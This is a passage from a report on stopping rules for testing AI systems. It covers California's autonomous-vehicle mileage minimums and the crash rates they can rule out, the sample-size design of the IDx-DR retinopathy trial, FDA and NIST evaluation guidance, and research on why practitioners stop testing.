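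## Regulations and practitioner studies: the stopping rules in use

A company can't collect millions of driverless miles until a regulator lets its cars onto the road, so the regulator has to decide on much less evidence. California now sets a minimum test distance for this decision. Medical regulators have been fixing test sizes in advance for longer. Less is known about how testers decide when to stop if no regulator is involved.

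### California's mileage minimum

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase and heavy vehicles 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, adds that low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles and that no other state requires a specific number of test miles.

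The table applies the zero-failure rule to these distances and to the totals for both phases. The last column gives the chance that human drivers would cover the same distance without an injury crash, at their average rate of 3.77 such crashes per million miles in Waymo's areas.

| Miles without an injury crash | Requirement | Crash rate ruled out, per million miles | Chance that human drivers would have no injury crash |
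|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low-speed vehicles, each phase | 300 | 96% |
| 50,000 | Light vehicles, each phase | 60 | 83% |
| 100,000 | Light vehicles, total | 30 | 69% |
| 500,000 | Heavy vehicles, each phase | 6 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | Heavy vehicles, total | 3 | 2% |

A car that completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have 16 times the human crash rate. It would need about 800,000 miles to show that its rate is no higher than the human one. Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. Combining the two phases helps less than the table suggests, because the safety driver in the first phase prevents some crashes. For trucks, the human benchmark is a rough guide, since it comes from cars on mostly urban roads.

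California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) bases the 50,000-mile minimum on the distances driven by companies the department had already approved for driverless testing, not on a crash rate. The truck figure comes from fleets tested outside California. The department considers these distances enough experience to apply for a permit, but promises not to rely on them alone. The 2025 proposal doesn't require a collision-free record. Applicants report any collision that caused injury, death or more than $1,000 of damage, and explain what they did about the cause.

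The 50,000-mile minimum is more useful for measuring frequent problems. If the driving system fails once every 1,000 miles, that distance will produce about 50 failures, enough to measure their rate to within 28%. The California DMV has also changed which problems companies must count. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated system was switched off, even as a precaution. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.

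The miles must also come from the roads and conditions in which the company wants to operate. Light vehicles must drive all of them in California, but trucks can drive up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 miles on comparable roads elsewhere. Matching the intended conditions makes the test more relevant, but leaves little evidence about any one condition. If 5% of a car's 50,000 miles are in rain, 2,500 rainy miles without an injury crash rule out only injury-crash rates above 1,200 per million miles.

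The law firm Covington counts seven kinds of later change that trigger additional test mileage and paperwork. The examples in the 2025 proposal include new areas, road types and vehicle models, but not a new version of the driving software. A new version would restart the count in a strict zero-failure test.

Most of the safety decision therefore depends on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe. It must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV can ask outside experts to help assess it. The DMV doesn't prescribe one engineering standard, because it recognises several valid approaches. Companies describe how their evidence supports the argument, but they don't have to submit all the evidence.

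Before approving a commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington points out that the regulations don't define this term. Without a maximum crash rate, nobody can calculate how many miles of testing would be enough.

The mileage minimum may not last. Sidley reports that the SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would bar states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case.

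### A medical trial with a fixed size

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first medical AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that contributed to the agency's decision to authorise it.

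The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. For each measure, the researchers set a level p₀ that the system had to beat and a higher level p₁ that they hoped it would reach. The standard formula for the number of patients is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

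The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a system that is only as good as p₀ to 2.5%. The value of z is 1.04 for an 85% chance of passing a system as good as p₁, and 1.28 for a 90% chance. With an 85% chance for sensitivity and a 90% chance for specificity, the formula gives exactly the trial's planned numbers.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level to beat, p₀ | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target, p₁ | 85% | 82.5% |
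| Patients required | 149 with the disease | 682 without it |
| Patients analysed | 198 | 621 |
| Correct results | 173 | 556 |
| Observed share correct | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Lower confidence limit | 81.1% | 86.5% |

Specificity needed many more patients mainly because its target was only five points above the level to beat, while the target for sensitivity was ten points above. Abràmoff and colleagues chose the targets partly to suit the number of patients they expected to enrol.

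The trial included fewer people without the disease than planned, but it passed on both measures because the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity were above the levels it had to exceed. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that the system exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The lower limit for specificity is above its target, but for sensitivity only the estimate is, so the true sensitivity could still be below 85%. If it were 87.4%, a trial would need about 1,900 patients with the disease to have an 85% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeded 85%.

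The researchers finished the system before the trial began, and an outside company kept the system and the results away from the system's maker. The trial had no interim analyses, so nobody could stop it when the results looked favourable.

Partway through, the researchers did change their recruitment, under a plan written in advance, and began looking for patients with high blood sugar to find enough people with the disease. The statistician who triggered this step hadn't seen the system's results or the patients' diagnoses. Of the patients analysed, 97 of the 500 recruited in the ordinary way had the disease, compared with 101 of the 319 recruited for their higher risk. The targeted recruitment also changed the mix of patients without the disease, so the researchers corrected the specificity, which raised the estimate from 89.5% to 90.7%.

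Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 had no usable comparison between the system and the experts. The experts' grading was incomplete for 40 of them, and the system rejected the other 33 people's photographs as too poor to use. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all 40 people with incomplete grading, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above the required 75%.

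An almost identical system had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points higher than in the trial. In the clinics, staff took the photographs after four hours of training, while the experts judged the patients from wider, three-dimensional images taken by specialist photographers. A larger laboratory test would have made the 97% estimate more precise, but it would not have shown how well the system would work in the clinics.

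### What the FDA and NIST ask for

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that the labelling of AI medical devices describe how the manufacturer tested them, including the sample size, the study sites, the performance criteria set in advance, and a confidence interval for every performance estimate. The labelling advice sets no minimum sample size, which makes sense because devices differ in their error rates and in the consequences of failure.

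The draft also recommends reporting performance for important subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex and disease severity, and for different clinics and equipment. This can require far more patients than an overall result. Measuring a sensitivity of 87% to within five percentage points takes about 174 patients with the disease in each subgroup, nearly as many as the whole IDx-DR trial had. In that trial, 19 patients had swelling at the centre of the retina on a detailed scan. The system flagged 16 of them (84%), with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 97%.

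These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA is still working on them. It has placed the final version in the lower of two priority groups on its list of planned guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency is at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In August it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate such devices before approval and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

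NIST's February 2026 guidance distinguishes between a benchmark's own questions and the wider population of questions. For language models, this distinction can matter more than the number of runs. If a model consistently answers 160 of 200 randomly chosen questions correctly and the other 40 wrongly, the margin of error for the wider population is about 5.5 points either way, however many times evaluators repeat the questions.

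The 2026 guide from the international network of AI measurement bodies also leaves the number of questions to the evaluator, advising them to weigh cost against statistical power. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, a 200-question test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points. An evaluator who cares about a two-point difference can therefore tell that the test is too small before paying for any runs.

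### What is known about testers' habits

Outside regulated fields, testers can stop because they have run out of money or time, because the model or the test set has reached a target score, or because they have met a statistical criterion. The available studies suggest that all of these occur, but don't show how common each one is.

**Budget.** Kao and colleagues write that practitioners often have a large pool of possible test inputs but limited money for labels and limited computing power. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) reviews 70 research papers, eight of which deal with the cost of testing, all in the car industry. Those eight mostly relied on simulation because thorough road testing would cost too much and take too long. Such papers show that cost limits testing, but not how often it determines when testing stops.

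The evidence that teams stop testing at a deadline comes mainly from software textbooks. Their authors know the industry well, but they give no figures and were mostly writing about ordinary software.

Testing can stop when a test set reaches a target score, and researchers have put much of their effort into measures that could provide one. Riccio and colleagues found that 24 of the 70 papers they reviewed used a criterion for judging whether a test set was adequate, and that these papers used or proposed 28 different criteria. Many of the criteria counted active neurons or measured how surprising the inputs were. Riccio and colleagues describe this as relatively wide adoption, but the adopters were researchers, who may use a criterion to generate or compare tests without using it to decide when to stop testing.

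Companies seem to find these measures harder to use. Kao and colleagues cite interviews by You and colleagues in which people who work with neural networks in industry said that the tools need different workflows, fit poorly with other software and sometimes have no public code. Better software would remove these obstacles, but meeting a coverage target still wouldn't reliably show that a model is safe.

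The IDx-DR trial shows that developers can set a statistical stopping criterion when a regulator expects one. Two of the papers that Riccio and colleagues reviewed addressed risk assessment during use or the estimation of failure probabilities. The review sorted papers by their main problem and did not record why testing stopped, so other papers may also have used statistics.

The reasons for stopping also overlap. The IDx-DR trial had a statistical stopping rule, but expected enrolment helped to determine its targets. A team that tests until its labelling budget is spent may have chosen that budget to get a confidence interval of a certain width. If such a team were asked for a single reason, its answer would be misleading.

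Riccio and colleagues' figures also depend on when and where they searched. They searched two databases in February 2019, before today's language models, and kept 47 of 1,175 candidate papers. By following citations from those 47, they found another 23 that the database search had missed. In one database, they searched only journals and conferences with "software" in the name, so they missed relevant work by machine-learning researchers. About 64% of the papers tested a model on its own and 27% tested a whole system, such as a car. These are shares of published research, and companies may divide their efforts quite differently.

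Interviews are better for learning why people avoid a method than for measuring how many do. People who agree to discuss testing may take it more seriously than their colleagues do, and they may describe their company's official procedure instead of what happens before a release. To find out how common each stopping rule is, researchers would need a random sample of projects and records of why testing stopped in each project. About 100 projects would be enough to estimate the share using each rule to within ten percentage points.
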